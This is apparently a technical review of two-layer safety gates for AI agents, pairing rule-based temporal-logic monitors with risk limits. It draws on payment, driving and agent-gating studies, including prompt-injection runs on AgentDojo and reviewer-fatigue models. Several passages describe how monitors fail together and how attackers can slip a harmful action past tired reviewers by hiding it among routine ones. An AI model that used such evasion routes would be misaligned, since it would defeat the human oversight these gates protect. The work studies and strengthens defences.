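The optional language model took about 2.5 seconds for each text it reviewed. It moved 1,492 texts from "review" to "block" but didn't change which texts the system allowed. Without it, the system sent 68.5% of texts to a person. If those referrals count as catches, the catch rate is 95% and the false-block rate is 11.7%. If only outright blocks count, the catch rate is 0.8% and the false-block rate is 1.5%.

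The test set also had a flaw. About two-thirds of the texts consisted of an original text inside one of five standard wrappers, and each wrapper appeared only on malicious texts or only on harmless ones. A rule that looked only for the malicious wrappers would have caught 73% of the malicious texts without blocking any harmless ones. Two layers that both respond to a clue like this would have a much lower joint miss rate in the test than against real attacks.

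### Two kinds of collision alarm

Two signals based on different information can still fail together when events move too quickly for either. *Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) compared two alarms on a simulated one-tenth-scale car crossing the path of six others. One alarm used 15 detectors based on distances, closing speeds and similar measurements, and sounded if any detector did.

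The other alarm, called dual stress, came from the car's controller. The controller plans each movement by solving an optimisation problem in which the car must keep a safe distance from every obstacle. The solution gives each of these constraints a multiplier, a number that measures how much the constraint restricts the plan. The alarm adds up the multipliers and sounds when the total is high. In each of six pairs of trials, another car cut in along exactly the same path, with the neighbouring lane open in one trial and blocked in the other. The stress stayed at zero when the lane was open and set off the alarm when it was blocked.

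In 2,000 test runs, the car had 309 collisions that braking could have prevented if a warning had come early enough:

| | Distance alarm in time | Distance alarm too late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress alarm in time | 128 | 85 | 213 |
| Stress alarm too late | 18 | 78 | 96 |
| Total | 146 | 163 | 309 |

Together, the alarms gave a timely warning of 75% of these collisions, compared with 47% for the distance alarm alone and 69% for the stress alarm alone. The researchers reran the 85 cases that only the stress alarm had caught, this time braking as soon as it sounded, and the car avoided 82 of the collisions.

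If the alarms had failed independently, both would have been too late in about 51 cases ($96 \times 163 / 309$) instead of 78. Together they counted as about 1.52 multiplication-equivalent layers; the lowest possible value was 1.29. In all 78 cases at least one alarm sounded, typically 0.05 seconds after the deadline. The danger had developed too quickly for both alarms, and the same kind of shared difficulty can make two judges fail together.

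The overlap also depended on sensor quality. With delayed, noisy and missing readings, the share of preventable collisions that only the distance alarm caught rose from 6% to 29%. A joint miss rate measured with good sensors would therefore not apply to faulty ones.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests a temporal-logic monitor together with a calibrated risk limit. Yang's rules don't use the history, and the judges' verdicts are not estimates of probability or loss. CASCADE merges its scores. Both collision alarms use measurements of the car and its surroundings, and neither uses temporal rules or estimates expected loss.

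The missing experiment would replay whole agent sessions through both layers, with the risk layer calibrated on separate sessions. The replayed sessions must include several kinds of harm, such as payments after revocation and payments on forged invoices. Researchers would record both layers' verdicts on every proposal, even when the first layer blocks it, because otherwise they couldn't tell what the other layer would have decided. They would report joint misses separately for each kind of harm, then repeat the test with attackers who can see each refusal and try again.

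The experiment would need far more harmful actions than Yang had. If each layer independently misses 5% of them, 560 harmful actions would produce an average of 1.4 joint misses. With 4,000, the average would be 10, and a joint miss rate twice as high would produce about 20, which is usually enough to distinguish the two rates.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical number of tests can justify assuming independent failures at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. A payments company can tolerate a higher failure rate than an aircraft manufacturer, so it could realistically run enough tests to check this assumption for its own gate.

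## Where the two layers disagree

Two checks with two possible verdicts each give four combinations. Payments A and B are examples of two of them, since both pass the company's rules but only A passes the risk limit. Three more payments complete the picture:

- Payment C is $500 to a supplier the company knows well, with a 0.1% chance of total loss. The agent has already paid out $9,800 that day.
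- Payment D repeats payment B after the company has revoked the agent's permission.
- Payment E is $3,000 for printer cartridges that don't fit any of the company's printers. The supplier is genuine and will deliver them.

| | Risk layer allows | Risk layer blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Logic monitor allows | A and E | B |
| Logic monitor blocks | C | D |

Payment C would take the day's total to $10,300, which breaks Rule 1, although its CVaR is only $10. Both layers miss Payment E. Its CVaR is close to zero because the risk model counts only money lost to fraud. If the model also counted wasted money, the payment would be certain to lose $3,000 and the gate would block it, but the model would then need data on which printers the company owns.

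The gate blocks B, C and D for different reasons. The reasons matter when someone has to decide whether to change a rule, the risk limit or neither.

### Why the verdicts differ

Payment C fails because the daily cap counts $500 to a trusted supplier the same as $500 to a stranger. The risk estimate is probably the better guide for this one payment, but the cap limits the damage when the estimates are wrong. With only the risk limit, the agent could make 1,000 payments like C in a day. If a criminal had changed the supplier's bank details, the company would lose $500,000 instead of at most $10,000.

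Rule 2 protects the company's right to withdraw the agent's permission for any reason. Any later payment violates that right, even if it does no financial harm, so a $50 payment to a genuine supplier after withdrawal passes the risk limit but breaks the rule. Better risk estimates wouldn't remove this disagreement, because both results are correct.

The layers may also have different time horizons. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car overtaking a long truck on a two-lane road, with a sign further on that forbids overtaking. A planner with a short horizon detects no problem until the sign comes within that horizon, and by then the car can no longer avoid breaking the rule. A monitor that checked only the next movement would allow the car to start overtaking, while a risk layer that simulated the whole manoeuvre could block it. In the payment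 example, the monitor has the longer horizon because the cap covers a whole day and the risk limit covers one payment.

The two layers can also disagree because they use different inputs. If a supplier changed its bank details yesterday, the company's payment records may look normal, and only a risk layer that also checks supplier files will have evidence for blocking the payment. Sometimes the inputs differ by accident. A risk layer that updates its supplier list overnight will treat a supplier approved this morning as unknown, and may block a payment that the monitor correctly allows.

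Finally, one layer may have a bad model or threshold. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of how well agents comply with policies, two of the researchers checked an LLM judge's verdicts on about 200 cases. None of the violations the judge reported on one critical policy were real, and only 18% were real on another.

Thresholds can cause errors even when every estimate is right. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) considers a monitor that turns each uncertain fact into a yes or no by comparing its probability with 50%. Suppose an email has two attachments, each with a 40% chance of containing personal data. The monitor treats both as clean and allows the email. But if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one contains personal data is $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$. A risk layer that combined the probabilities would block the email.

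### Agreement based on the same error

Agreement between the layers proves little if both use the same faulty information. Suppose a shared record is wrong for 1% of harmful payments, and both layers allow those payments. For the other 99%, each layer independently misses 5%. The monitor then allows 5.95% of all harmful payments. The risk layer catches only 79% of those, not the 95% a company might expect, and wrong records account for about four-fifths of the harmful payments that both layers miss.

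Sensors cause the same problem. *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) describes a monitor with LTL rules based on traffic law. In simulation, the car obeyed the lights at 30, 50 and 70 km/h, but within 25 metres of the lights the system had trouble telling the relevant one from others beside it. If it picked a green light meant for another lane, the monitor would let the car continue, and a risk layer using the same light would underestimate the danger.

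In software agents, both layers may rely on the same tool description. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, explain that a false description can cause errors in both the authorisation check and the risk check, and that no change to the risk setting fixes this. Their remedy includes comparing each description with a trusted copy.

A gate can also allow for several possible readings instead of relying on one. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, study an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway using a camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position, and conformal calibration turns each estimate into a set of positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows a steering action only if it would be acceptable at every position in the set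 $S$:

$$\text{allowed}(S) = \bigcap_{s \in S} \text{allowed}(s).$$

A payments gate could treat a badly scanned invoice the same way. If the amount might be $900 or $9,000, the gate would pay only if both layers allowed both amounts. This wouldn't help if the true amount was missing from the set of possible amounts, which can happen up to 5% of the time at a 95% setting. The method also makes the gate stricter, because a larger set leaves fewer permitted actions and sometimes none.

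### When no action passes both checks

Suppose a van stops suddenly in front of a car on a road with a solid centre line. The car can brake in its lane or steer across the line. The rules forbid crossing, and the risk limit allows at most a 1% chance of a collision.

| Action | Chance of a collision | Logic monitor | Risk layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 30% | Allow | Block |
| Cross the line | 0.2% | Block | Allow |

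This is a deadlock, because each layer vetoes the only action that the other permits.

The payments gate can always block a payment, but a badly chosen pair of checks could prevent the company from ever paying a supplier. Suppose the risk layer blocks a new supplier's invoices until a $1 test payment has arrived, while a rule forbids any payment without an invoice. The test payment has no invoice, so the rule blocks it, and the risk layer then keeps blocking the supplier's invoices.

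*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports a similar trap within a single set of rules. The program it describes uses a language model to turn written policies into rules for a gate. One policy required the agent to authenticate the user before doing anything else, and the resulting rule blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two lookup tools the agent needed to authenticate anyone. Comparing the rules with the list of tools can reveal this kind of mistake without a theorem prover or another language model. For an airline's policies, such checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules.

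Checking the rules alone won't find a deadlock between the two layers, so designers also need to test the layers together. Scarbro and colleagues call a state "stuck" if the shield allows no action in it, and suggest measuring before deployment how often this happens. Looking further ahead or changing the risk limit can make stuck states less likely.

Stuck states can occur because the shield has an absolute limit, which blocks every action above a fixed level of risk. A relative limit, measured from the safest action available, always permits at least that action, even if it is dangerous. If the rules first excluded crossing the line, a relative limit would let the car brake in its lane, despite a 30% chance of hitting the van.

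It's often better to avoid the situation altogether. Aniculaesei and Elhajji's monitor deals with the "dilemma zone" at an amber light, where a car is too close to stop safely but too far away to clear the junction before the light turns red. Suppose that a car travels at 20 m/s, takes one second to react and brakes at 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is

$$20 \times 1 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 4} = 70 \text{ m}.$$

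At 20 m/s, a car covers 60 m during a three-second amber light. If we ignore the width of the junction, a car between 60 and 70 m away is in a dilemma zone, where it can neither stop nor get through before red. At 15 m/s, the car needs about 43 m to stop and covers 45 m during amber, so there is no dilemma zone. A gate could therefore avoid the problem by slowing the car to 15 m/s as it approaches the junction.

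### Which layer should give way

Designers have proposed several ways to handle disagreements and deadlocks. Applied to the earlier examples, they would have these results:

| Policy | Payment B | Payment C | Car behind the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either veto wins | Block | Block | Use the fallback |
| Rules outrank risk | Warn, but allow | Block | Brake in lane |
| Ranked rulebook | Block | Block | Cross the line |
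| Escalate to a person | Ask | Ask | No time to ask |

Blocking an action whenever either layer rejects it keeps the guarantees of both layers, but the company loses useful payments such as C. In a deadlock, the gate uses the fallback, which for the car may be braking in its lane, an action the gate has just blocked. The policy therefore works well only if a safe fallback exists.

Zhong and colleagues give a hard safety check priority over the risk estimate. Their check covers a robot's geometry and movement limits, not temporal-logic rules. Because the risk model only ranks the actions that pass, its errors can't weaken the constraints. Under this selection rule alone, however, a robot with only one permitted action would take it however high its estimated risk. If no action is permitted, the robot tries four fallbacks in order until one works: braking, backing up to an earlier position,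 searching for a new plan and asking for a human operator. They recommend reporting how often each fallback is needed, because a robot that constantly stops could still have few collisions.

For software agents, Dantas and colleagues suggest using probabilistic monitors for early warnings and reserving hard blocks for violations that are both severe and nearly certain. They worry that blocking every suspected violation would drive agents towards other unsafe routes. But a warning wouldn't necessarily stop payment B, especially if the agent was following an attacker's instructions.

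The risk score can also come first. *Springdrift* (2026), a system for running long-lived agents, accepts low-scoring actions immediately and uses deterministic norms to resolve borderline cases. A payments gate with this design would allow payment C, because the payment's low risk would let it skip the check against the cap.

A ranked rulebook lets a system break a lower-ranked rule when it can't satisfy all of its rules. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks avoiding collisions first, then staying within a solid line, then staying within a dashed one, with speed rules lower down. In one simulation, a lane change would have caused a collision, so the car broke a speed rule by stopping in its lane. Formally, plan A is at least as good as plan B if, for every rule that A breaks more seriously than B, there is a higher-ranked rule that A breaks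 less seriously.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, extends this to uncertain outcomes. Each rule has its own risk measure $\rho$, such as VaR or CVaR, and its own limit $\gamma$. A plan counts as breaking the rule only by the amount that its risk exceeds the limit:

$$\max(\rho - \gamma,\; 0).$$

In the paper's example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding pedestrians ranks above staying in lane, which ranks above both traffic flow and passenger comfort.

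| Plan | Chance of hitting a pedestrian | Lesser rules affected |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | Traffic flow |
| Stop abruptly | 0% | Traffic flow and comfort |
| Move 1 m out of lane | 0% | Staying in lane |

When the car slows gently, a collision becomes more likely because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. If the limit on the chance of a collision is 0.1%, the car keeps going. Under a stricter limit, it moves over if the lane rule tolerates a deviation of one metre, and otherwise it stops. The ranking of the options is the same in each case, so the choice depends on the limits.

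An accident in Romania inspired the example. A Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen into the road. The example's collision rule covers only pedestrians, so it would miss the danger of hitting another car.

Wongpiromsarn also proves that when some plan satisfies every limit, the best plans are exactly the ones that do. A rulebook would therefore block payment C as long as the agent could wait until tomorrow without breaking another rule. If the company added a rule to pay invoices on time and ranked it above the cap, the payment could go through on its due date.

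Rulebooks reduce some of the monitor's certainty. If the risk layer overestimates the danger of staying in lane, the car may cross a solid line unnecessarily. The ranking of rules can also be controversial. The original rulebooks paper, *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), simulates an unavoidable crash caused by a vehicle travelling the wrong way. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit a vehicle in the opposite lane, which gave it more room to slow down. When causing a collision counted as worse than being in one caused by someone else, the car stayed in its lane and crashed at a higher speed.

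A more limited approach is to write the exceptions into the rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a rule that lets a car cautiously cross a solid line to pass a stalled vehicle. Similarly, the company could allow an extra $1,000 a day for suppliers on an approved list, which would let payment C through. The monitor would still be deterministic, but somebody would have to think of each exception in advance.

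Escalation avoids this by asking a person about the unusual case. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) uses a calibrated risk score to decide when to ask. Its gate blocks any plan with two or more critical rule violations. If there is only one, it blocks the plan when the risk score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user. On 128 synthetic plans, the gate chose the right response from four options in 64% of cases, compared with 37% for rules alone. The two versions separated safe plans from unsafe ones equally well, so the score improved only the choice of response.

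This policy also weakens the rules. If a payment after revocation counted as one critical violation and had a low risk score, the gate would send it to the user, who could approve it. That would be acceptable only if the user had the authority to restore the agent's permission.

A system can also let a language-model judge override the rules when it is confident, but the results are mixed. In *AgentTrust*, Yang tested a judge that could escalate an action only when it was confident. On 630 actions of a kind that the rules already handled well, the miss rate fell from 6.1% to 0.9% with no increase in false blocks. *AskALCF* (2026) had less success with a support system for users of high-performance computers, in which rules and a judge both classify the cause of each problem. The judge's confidence reflected the amount of evidence, not the probability of being right, and was often highest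 when the judge and the rules already agreed. The system therefore lets the judge overturn the rules only under seven named conditions.

### Learning from the disagreements

A log of disagreements gives people a short list of cases to review. In *AskALCF*, the rules and the judge disagreed on 354 of 2,169 exchanges, or 16.3%. A payments gate can build such a list only if it records both verdicts. If the gate stops at the monitor's veto, payments C and D look the same in the log, so it should still run the risk check after a veto, when the check no longer delays a decision.

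Yu and colleagues show how much a few cases can reveal. They compared a rule-based checker with an LLM judge on 159 actions by airline and retail agents, such as changing a booking. The checker measured violations and was separate from the gate. It disagreed with the judge on 77 actions:

| Explanation | Cases |
|---|---|
| The judge made an error | 30 |
| The policy had two reasonable interpretations | 43 |
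| The checker missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

In four cases, the judge classified a booking made 23 hours earlier as too old for a 24-hour cancellation period. Many of the disputes over interpretation were about whether a customer's "yes" could cover several changes or only one, and these needed a clearer policy rather than a better checker.

The three misses showed that the checker lacked two rules, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for an identical one. Adding them raised the measured violation rate from 3.3% to 6.9% among retail actions that had passed the gate. The increase came from 21 violations of these two kinds that the gate had already allowed but the checker hadn't counted.

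The company could find missing rules in a similar way. Suppose that the risk layer blocks several payments like B, and staff discover that most are forged invoices with new bank details. The company could then forbid payments to a new account until someone has confirmed it by phone:

$$G(\text{pay to new account} \to P\,\text{confirmed}).$$

If the monitor kept a separate record for each account, it would block such payments even when the risk layer underestimated the danger. *VEPA* (2026) uses a language model for this kind of maintenance. The model identifies the rule or gap that caused a wrong verdict, checks whether any correct verdicts depend on the existing rule, and then proposes the smallest edit.

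Before using a new rule, the company should replay old payments to see what the rule would have blocked. Yu and colleagues replayed recorded conversations and found that one rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls it covered in tasks the agent had completed successfully.

Logs can also show that a threshold no longer suits current conditions. Suppose the risk layer used to block 20 of every 1,000 payments that passed the rules, and eight of the 20 were forged. It now blocks 90, but still only eight are forged. Chance alone would rarely raise the number from 20 to more than 30. Ordinary invoices are probably receiving higher scores, perhaps because the company has many new suppliers. Conformal calibration on the same forgeries wouldn't fix this, because it doesn't use acceptable payments. The company would have to update the risk model.

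A fall from 20 blocks to five would be harder to interpret. There may be fewer forgeries, or criminals may have learned to make forgeries that score below the threshold. A log of disagreements doesn't show which explanation is right, because it leaves out forgeries that both layers allow. The company therefore also needs to review a random sample of the payments that both layers allowed. If 1% of them were mistakes, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. The review could also find purchases like payment E, which would never appear in the log.

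The company should measure any improvement on new cases, not the ones that prompted the change. The rules Yang tested, for example, did much worse on the held-out set than on cases developers had already used to improve them.

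## What two vetoes cost

A new rule or a lower threshold may stop more forged invoices, but it can also stop genuine ones. The gate misses a harmful payment only if both layers miss it, whereas either layer can block an acceptable payment alone. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the layers' false-block rates, the gate's rate is

$$P(\text{false block}) = q_1 + q_2 - P(\text{both block}).$$

If each layer independently blocks 2% of acceptable actions, the gate blocks 3.96% of them. Over 50 acceptable actions, the chance of at least one false block is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, compared with 64% for a single layer. To keep that chance at 5%, each layer could block only about one acceptable action in 1,950.

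When the two layers make the same mistakes, the gate misses more harmful actions but falsely blocks fewer acceptable ones. Its false-block rate stays at 2% if both layers always block the same acceptable actions, and rises to 4% if they never do. The ideal pair would miss different harmful actions and falsely block the same acceptable ones. Ray points out that overlap on harmful actions can vary separately from overlap on acceptable ones, because they are different sets of actions. A company that has measured its joint misses still has to measure its joint false blocks.

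### False alarms in Yang's tests

Besides the 560 harmful actions, Yang's test set contained 379 that a gate should allow. Yang collected verdicts from the three Claude judges several times, and the number of false alarms varied widely:

| Judge | Main collection | Repeat with fixed model versions | Earlier collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 16 (4.2%) | 18 (4.7%) | 4 (1.1%) |
| Sonnet | 4 (1.1%) | 76 (20.1%) | 6 (1.6%) |
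| Haiku | 18 (4.7%) | 13 (3.4%) | 9 (2.4%) |

According to Yang's records, the same version of Sonnet produced both the 76 false alarms and the 6. The difference was how Yang presented the actions, including the instructions and the number of actions in each batch. A company that measures false alarms in one setup and deploys the judge in another could get far more of them than it expected.

Some of the variation looks like a trade-off between misses and false alarms. The newer Sonnet in the main collection missed 95 harmful actions and raised 4 false alarms, while the older one in the repeat missed 21 and raised 76. But Opus made more errors of both kinds in the repeat than in the earlier collection, with misses rising from 48 to 72 and false alarms from 4 to 18.

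Yang also compared the rules with the DeepSeek judge on 246 of the acceptable actions. Each raised 17 false alarms, six of them on the same actions, so a gate using both would have raised false alarms on 28 actions, or 11.4% of the 246. The six were harmless commands that looked like data theft or probing. The rules shared at most one false alarm with any of the other four judges, so a gate combining the rules with one of those judges would have raised at most one fewer than the sum of their separate false alarms.

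### The best possible trade-off

A designer can reduce a risk layer's misses by lowering its threshold, but only by accepting more false blocks. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933, gives the best trade-off available. Let $I$ be everything the layer can observe before the action takes effect. The best rule calculates the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda(I) = \frac{P(I \mid \text{harmful})}{P(I \mid \text{acceptable})}$$

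and blocks the actions with the highest ratios first, continuing until the miss rate is low enough. No other rule that uses $I$ has fewer false blocks at that miss rate. Plotting the lowest possible false-block rate against each miss rate gives a curve called the Neyman–Pearson frontier.

Suppose the risk layer can observe only whether a supplier is new and whether a known supplier has changed its bank details. The percentages are invented:

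| Evidence | Share of harmful payments | Share of acceptable payments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| Known supplier, new bank details | 25% | 8% | 3.1 |
| Known supplier, same details | 15% | 90% | 0.17 |

Blocking only payments to new suppliers misses 40% of harmful payments and blocks 2% of acceptable ones. Also blocking payments with changed bank details reduces misses to 15% but raises false blocks to 10%. Reaching zero misses requires blocking everything, as calibration did for all 23 of Ray's judges at a 5% target.

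Suppose the company adds another layer that uses the same evidence. One layer blocks new suppliers and the other blocks changed bank details. Together they miss 15% and falsely block 10%, the same as a single layer that blocks both groups. However many such layers the company adds, their combined decision is still a rule based on $I$, so it can't do better than the frontier for $I$.

This argument doesn't apply to a two-layer gate whose layers use different information, such as one where only the logic monitor has a record of a revocation. Extra information never makes the best possible rule worse, and often improves it.

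But real judges are not the best possible rule, so extra information can help or harm them. When Yang showed the DeepSeek judge a human-written description of each action in the held-out set, its misses fell from 5 of 87 to 0, and its false-alarm rate fell from 22.4% to 8.6%. The descriptions often gave away the answer, so a real gate would probably gain less. By contrast, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that its classifier did worse when it also received the agent's messages and tool results, possibly because the agent's explanations influenced it.

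Combining imperfect judges can also bring a gate closer to the frontier without any new information. In Ray's tests, the best of three judges scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen ordinary request 81.4% of the time, counting ties as half. Averaging the three judges' scores raised this to 83.9%, though Ray didn't test whether the difference was more than chance.

### Requiring two votes to block

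Anthropic's classifier blocks an action only if both of its stages flag it, whereas either layer of a two-veto gate can block an action alone. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage, which reasons before answering, reviews only those. A false block therefore requires both stages to err, but an error by either one can let through an action that should have been blocked.

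| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages must object | 0.4% | 17% |

The miss rates are imprecise because there were only 52 overreaching actions, all real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. If either stage could block an action alone, the false-block rate would be at least 8.5%. If errors were independent, about 99% of runs with 50 harmless actions would then contain a false block, compared with 18% at a false-block rate of 0.4%.

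A false block also does less harm if the agent can recover from it. Anthropic's gate returns each refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task. The gate stops the agent and escalates to a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. In the household tests of *ProbGuard*, warning the agent instead of stopping it let it complete far more tasks, but also allowed more unsafe behaviour.

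### When the agent reacts to a block

The Neyman–Pearson frontier describes a single decision that doesn't affect what the agent proposes next. But after a refusal, an agent may give up, try again or look for another route. Ray uses two simple systems to show why these responses matter.

In payment terms, an agent in each system proposes two payments, and the risk layer gives every payment the same score. The first payment is harmful with probability $q$. If the gate allows it, the second is always acceptable. The systems differ only after a block:

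- In system A, the second payment is still acceptable.
- In system B, the agent tries something else, and the second payment is harmful with probability $p$.

Without a gate, the two systems produce identical records, and the risk layer has identical error rates in both. Suppose the company wants no harmful payments at all. The gate must block the first payment in either system, because it can't determine whether that payment is harmful. In system A, it can then allow the second. In system B, it must block that one too. The expected numbers of false blocks are

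$$\text{A: } 1-q, \qquad \text{B: } (1-q) + (1-p).$$

If $q$ is 10% and $p$ is 20%, these are 0.9 and 1.7. The company can't tell from past runs without a gate which of the two figures will apply, so it has to test the agent with the gate switched on.

A gate can block fewer acceptable proposals at the same level of risk by taking its earlier blocks into account. In another of Ray's models, the agent makes one more proposal after a block. That proposal is harmful 60% of the time if the blocked one had a high score, but 2% if it had a low score. The judge gives the new proposal the same score in both cases. To keep the chance of harm at 5%, a gate that uses the earlier score has to block an average of 0.55 acceptable proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for a gate that doesn't. Refused payments never enter the trace, so the risk layer in the payment example would also need access to the gate's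 log.

### Running agents with the gate on

Ray also ran a small language-model agent on AgentDojo's office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with an attack planted in each run. The gates were LLM judges with fixed thresholds, so these tests involved neither a logic monitor nor a calibrated risk limit. Each condition had 949 runs:

| | No gate | Strict gate | Lighter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls stopped | 0% | 78% | 12% |
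| Successful attacks | 45 (4.7%) | 4 (0.4%) | 30 (3.2%) |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The lighter gate's reduction in attacks was not statistically significant. The strict gate prevented 41 attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by about 70. Attacks are rarer in ordinary use, so more tasks would be lost for each attack prevented. If only one run in 100 contained an attack and the gate reduced task completion by the same amount, the company would lose about 170 tasks per attack prevented.

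The share of calls stopped poorly predicted how much task completion fell. On banking tasks, the strict gate stopped 91% of calls and all 12 attacks that had succeeded without it, yet task completion fell only from 38.2% to 37.5%. On office tasks, it stopped 85% of calls and cut completion from 26.4% to 16.3%, although no attack had succeeded there without a gate.

Good results on a fixed test set did not guarantee a useful gate either. Gemma-2-9B, Ray's reference judge in the earlier tests, did not significantly reduce successful attacks at any of the three thresholds Ray tried. At the strictest threshold, it stopped 35% of calls in the banking tasks and reduced task completion from 41% to 33%, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9.

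Some attacks succeeded only when a gate was present. Ray repeated 389 of the runs and matched each gated run with an ungated run of the same task and attack:

| | Attack succeeded only without the gate | Attack succeeded only with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict gate | 34 | 5 |
| Lighter gate | 29 | 22 |

Blocking an action can lead the agent into a different attack, and Ray takes the attacks in the last column, which succeeded only with a gate, as proof. These counts don't establish how often that happens, because random variation between runs could also explain some of those attacks. When Ray repeated the same tasks without any gate, the number of successful attacks fell from 45 to 38.

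### The time two checks take

Almost all of the delay comes from the risk layer. In Yang's AgentTrust system, analysing an action and matching it against the rules typically takes less than a millisecond, and the full rule check takes a few milliseconds. Yang sets no time limit for the LLM judge. AgentTrust saves time by calling the judge only when the rules return a warning or flag the action for review.

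A gate that requires both verdicts can't take this shortcut. If the risk layer were a language model that took 2.5 seconds per action, as CASCADE's did, it would add about two minutes to a run of 50 actions. Anthropic reduces the delay by letting the agent edit files within the user's project without running the classifier, since the user can inspect those edits later through version control.

A simpler risk model can be much faster. *ProbGuard* took 430 milliseconds to calculate a probability from its Markov chain. When these probabilities were calculated in advance, each decision took 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest models and less than 50 milliseconds for a model with 32 states. The driving version took about 100 milliseconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels two metres.

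### The burden on reviewers

Sending blocked actions to a person works only if that person examines them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. It then studied its own product by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

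The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed, so giving both a veto would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If a person had needed to confirm each block, the gate would have stopped only 137 commands, or 13%. People might do better when a classifier has already flagged a command, but the study didn't test this. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose.

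Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how tiredness could make a stricter gate less safe. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first $C$ actions, then becomes less reliable. After $\ell$ reviews, the probability of a correct decision on a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\; \ell - C)).$$

With $C = 25$ and a set of 125 mostly difficult actions, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 64% of the actions let 42% through. This result follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires, and Turan didn't test real reviewers. Anthropic's study supports the assumption that people become less careful, but its testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start.

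An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful action among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation, when the gate sent 88% of routine actions for review, hiding the harmful action among 50 routine ones gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the gate sent only 26% for review, the attack didn't begin to succeed until there were about 100 routine actions.

Reviewers may disagree about which blocks are false. Turan asked a language model to judge the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer rated 45 safe, and the pragmatic one rated 87 safe. A gate tuned to the cautious reviewer would seem far too strict to the pragmatic one.

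The kind of approval question may matter as well as the number of questions. Claude Code users rejected only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the agent's plans. A payments gate could similarly group related invoices so that a person reviews a supplier's new bank details once, instead of reviewing every payment to that supplier.
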